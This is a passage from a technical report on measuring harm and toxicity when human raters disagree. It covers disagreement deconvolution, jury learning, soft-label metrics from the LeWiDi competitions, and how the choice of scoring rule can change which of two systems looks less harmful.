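Cabitza and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question, so that a clear majority can be statistically significant. With 12 raters, a split of ten to two meets the usual 5% standard, but nine to three does not. They also advise researchers to recruit raters with varied backgrounds, ask how confident the raters are, and report how they were chosen and paid. The Perspectivist Data Manifesto also calls for researchers to publish every individual rating with their datasets. The comparison of rater groups in DICES required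 this kind of data.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to measure how often a classifier agrees with individual people. They first estimate each rater's stable opinion, meaning the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question repeatedly. This requires an estimate of p, the probability that a single answer differs from the person's usual one. If someone answers a yes-or-no question twice, the two answers will differ with probability

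r = 2p(1 − p)

Researchers can observe r when a dataset contains repeated questions, and solve for p:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments from a Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which included about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p was about 0.18. The next step adjusts the observed share of toxic ratings:

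stable share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

This is the correction for evaluator error from the start of the report, applied to each rater as an evaluator with a true-positive rate of 1 − p and a false-positive rate of p. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the formula gives a stable toxic share of 65%. The paper's worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic, and sets aside the remaining 18% as labels that do not reflect a stable opinion. The method discards those labels before scoring, so its balance between toxic and non-toxic is nearly the same as the formula's.

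Finally, the method draws ten labels for each comment according to the adjusted shares and compares the classifier's prediction with each one. A classifier that predicts the majority label on a comment with a 65–35 split is correct about 65% of the time.

According to the paper's abstract, this corrects performance on the toxicity task from 0.95 to 0.73 ROC AUC (called AUROC above). In the paper itself, the two figures belong to different classifiers.

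| Classifier | Against majority labels | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 0.95 | – |
| A popular public model | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Imaginary classifier that always matches the majority | 1.00 | 0.734 |

The 0.73 is the imaginary classifier's score, which Gordon and colleagues present as the best any classifier could achieve. That is true for yes-or-no decisions, but a classifier that returned graded scores could rank comments by the share of people who consider them toxic, and would get a higher ROC AUC. The abstract's comparison still gives a fair idea of the size of the drop, since the one real model they tested fell by about 0.25.

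The figure of 0.73 also depends on how well the method removes inconsistent answers. The imaginary classifier scores 0.697 with no correction and 0.806 with another way of estimating p. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times. The correction moved the ROC AUC only about 36% of the way from its uncorrected value to the value based on people's usual answers. If the same is true of the whole dataset, 0.73 is somewhat too low.

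Even so, disagreement matters much more for toxicity than for many other tasks. The imaginary classifier recognised only 49% of individual "toxic" opinions, because many came from people whom the other raters outvoted. A similar classifier was 63% accurate at judging the credibility of news articles and 91% accurate at recognising objects in images.

This limits the size of the effect that an evaluator can detect in a harm-reduction study. A yes-or-no classifier with a ROC AUC of 0.734 has a Youden's J of 0.47. If its error rates were the same for both systems, the measured fall in individual objections would be slightly less than half the true fall, even though the classifier never contradicted a majority.

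### Predicting each rater's answer

Another approach is to train a model to predict each annotator's ratings separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this with a shared network that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. Each output is trained only on the texts that annotator rated. For a new text, the model predicts every annotator's answer, and researchers can count the predicted votes or measure how much they vary. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, this worked as well as or better than training on combined labels. The variation between outputs also matched real disagreement better than traditional estimates of uncertainty.

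Jury learning lets the user decide whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on toxicity ratings from 0 to 4, collected in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. The model predicts each rater's rating from information about the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographic groups. A user then assigns the 12 seats of a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The program draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

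Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model that used only the text was off by 0.90, and a version with information about groups but not individuals was off by 0.81. The standard model did worst for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning. On comments that ten people had rated, jury learning's predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model.

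Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from platforms such as Discord and Reddit to see what juries they would choose, and analysed 16 of those juries. Non-White raters' share of the seats was 2.9 times their share in the original data. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

The 14% figure comes from comparing the juries' predicted verdicts with those of a standard classifier, so it combines the effect of choosing a different jury with the effect of using a different model. Running the jury model with a panel that matched the original raters would separate the two. The figure also includes changes in either direction, so the overall rate of toxicity could have moved by anything from 0 to 14 percentage points. Because the model predicted the votes, the result does not show that 14% of verdicts would change if real juries with these members judged the comments.

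### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". The Learning With Disagreements competitions compare systems using soft-label scoring, which measures how closely a model's predicted shares match the annotators' actual shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which received entries from 15 teams and added the task of predicting each annotator's answer.

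For questions with separate categories, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted shares pₖ and the real shares qₖ:

D = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

If a model predicts that 30% of raters will say yes and 60% do, the Manhattan distance is 0.6, the sum of a 0.3 error on "yes" and a 0.3 error on "no". For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If every rater chose 5, predicting that everyone would choose 4 gives a distance of 1, and predicting that everyone would choose 1 gives a distance of 4. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

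The table compares the best system for each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer from the training data. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which use rating scales, individual error is the average distance from the true rating as a percentage of the scale. For the other datasets, it is the share of wrong predictions.

| Dataset | Raters | Distance, best | Distance, baseline | Individual error, best | Individual error, baseline |
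|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Inference between sentences | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The largest improvements came on the two datasets in which the same four people rated the items and explained their answers. The irony dataset had hundreds of raters and about five ratings per item. On it, the best system's predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average, and only the overall winner predicted individuals significantly better than the baseline. Toxicity datasets usually look more like the irony data. None of the four datasets concerned harm, although the 2023 competition included hate speech and misogyny. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the systems would predict new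 raters.

Gordon and colleagues (2021) object that a model could predict the distribution of ratings perfectly and still make decisions that many users dislike, because a website must either remove a comment or keep it. This matters less for a study of harm reduction, which can average ratings over many outputs without deciding whether each one is harmful.

The 2025 test used a soft-label score on safety data, but the score measured how well language models predicted DICES ratings, not how safe their own replies were.

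### How the scoring rule can change the winner

Researchers who keep every rating still have to turn the ratings into a result. In an invented example, ten raters, six from one group and four from another, judge 100 outputs from each of two systems.

| Who finds the output harmful | Outputs from System A | Outputs from System B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten raters | 5 | 2 |
| All four in the smaller group, nobody else | 15 | 0 |
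| Two from each group | 0 | 30 |
| Nobody | 80 | 68 |

A majority vote counts only the outputs in the first row. The mean rating is the average share of raters who find an output harmful, which for System A is 5% + 15% × 0.4, or 11%. The worst-group rate is the higher result when that average is calculated separately for each group.

| Measure | System A | System B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
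| Majority vote | 5% | 2% | B |
| Mean rating | 11% | 14% | A |
| Larger group's rate | 5% | 12% | A |
| Smaller group's rate | 20% | 17% | B |
| Worst-group rate | 20% | 17% | B |

Majority vote and the worst-group rate both favour System B, but for different reasons. Majority vote does not count the 30 outputs from System B that four people objected to. The worst-group rate counts them, but gives more weight to the 15 outputs from System A that the whole smaller group found harmful. Majority vote favours System B even though most members of the larger group would see less harm in System A.

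When groups are small, one will usually look stricter than the others by chance, so a worst-group rate tends to overstate the harm by picking the highest rate. The measure also requires information about the annotators that many datasets lack. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), an earlier survey found that only a few datasets with individual ratings recorded who the annotators were, although more such data has appeared since.

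### Noise mistaken for opinion

An evaluation that keeps every rating also keeps careless ones. The disagreement deconvolution removes some of this noise, but it relies on consistency, so it misses people who click "safe" every time without reading. It can also remove too much because, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, people who change their answer may find both answers acceptable.

Low agreement does not prove that a question is a matter of opinion. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of the perspectivist proposal, mention a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. They suggest judging how much agreement to expect on a task before deciding whether to keep several labels or combine them. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

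Random noise, like other evaluator errors that affect two systems equally, shrinks the gap between them without reversing it. At the average p of 0.12 in the Jigsaw data, a true gap of 10 percentage points in the mean rating would appear as about 7.6 points. Carelessness is a more serious problem for claims about disagreement, because it can make a harmless output look controversial.

### Why individuals are hard to predict

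An annotator's demographic group is a poor guide to how that person will label a text. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tested this by adding layers for demographic groups to models that predict each annotator's toxicity labels, and the predictions did not significantly improve. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found a similar result for language models. Training them on annotators' gender, age, race and education hardly improved their predictions, while training them on each annotator's own ratings led to a relatively large improvement.

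These results support modeling individuals rather than groups, and they count against filling a panel with simulated people who differ only in their demographic labels. They don't rule out a worst-group rate calculated from real ratings, because that rate describes the group's average without predicting anything about its members.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' ratings on 46 datasets, several of them about hate speech or toxicity. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators whose ratings differed more often from other people's ratings of the same texts. The number of texts an annotator had rated was not significantly associated with better predictions.

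Part of this pattern is probably unavoidable, since someone who answers carelessly will disagree with others and be hard to predict. But it also means a simulated jury may be least accurate for sincere dissenters, the people perspectivism is meant to include. Researchers who rely on predicted ratings should therefore check them against real ones, separately for people who often disagree with the majority.

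### The cost of more ratings

Twelve ratings per output cost four times as much as three, and Cabitza and colleagues list this expense as a main drawback of their proposal. The number of ratings needed depends on the measure. A reliable majority verdict or soft label for each output requires many raters, but a mean rating does not.

Suppose a large population would rate System A's outputs in the proportions of the example above, and a study can collect 10,000 ratings. Ten ratings for each of 1,000 outputs would estimate the mean with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. One rating for each of 10,000 outputs would reduce this to about 0.3 points, if the study draws many different raters at random. The same approach works for the average rate within each group. A single rating per output would not show whether the objections concentrate on a few outputs or spread over many, so researchers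 might collect extra ratings for a smaller sample.

### Who chooses the jury

Somebody must still decide who sits on a jury or how much weight each group receives. Gordon and colleagues argue in *Jury Learning* that ordinary datasets already contain such a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately. In their data, the panel that labeled an item was on average 74% White. They want developers to make the choice openly, and suggest that a community's members could agree on a jury.

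A developer that discloses its jury could still have tried several and published the one that finds the least harm. Choosing the jury before scoring would prevent this. The developer could also report how much the jury would have to change to reverse the result. Jury learning includes a search for the smallest such change for a single comment, and the same idea applies to a comparison of systems. In the example above, System A has the lower mean rating unless the smaller group holds at least nine of the 12 seats. A reader unsure whether to give that group four seats or six can therefore accept the mean-rating result without deciding.

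### Personal opinions and written rules

Perspectivist methods suit some claims about harm better than others. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to instruct raters. Descriptive annotation asks for raters' own opinions, as a survey does, while prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one written rule regardless of their opinions. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one and document it, because the choice determines which claims the labels can support.

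If a developer claims that a new model breaks the company's policy less often, prescriptive annotation is appropriate. Raters should apply the policy even if they disagree with it, and disagreement between raters points to a mistake or an unclear rule. Training the raters and resolving their differences improves the measure. If the developer claims that people will find the new model less offensive, it needs descriptive ratings from the people concerned. Training those raters to agree would remove the differences the study was meant to measure.

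The two approaches can conflict in content moderation. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a moderation system, while in jury learning, the developer must choose between competing opinions about moderation. A website could use both approaches by surveying its members to decide on a rule and then training raters to apply it.

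A written rule does not guarantee agreement, however. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of removed posts, and another in which a definition of hate speech did little to make annotators agree. Researchers who use prescriptive annotation should still publish the individual ratings, so that others can see how consistently the raters applied the rule to the old and new models.
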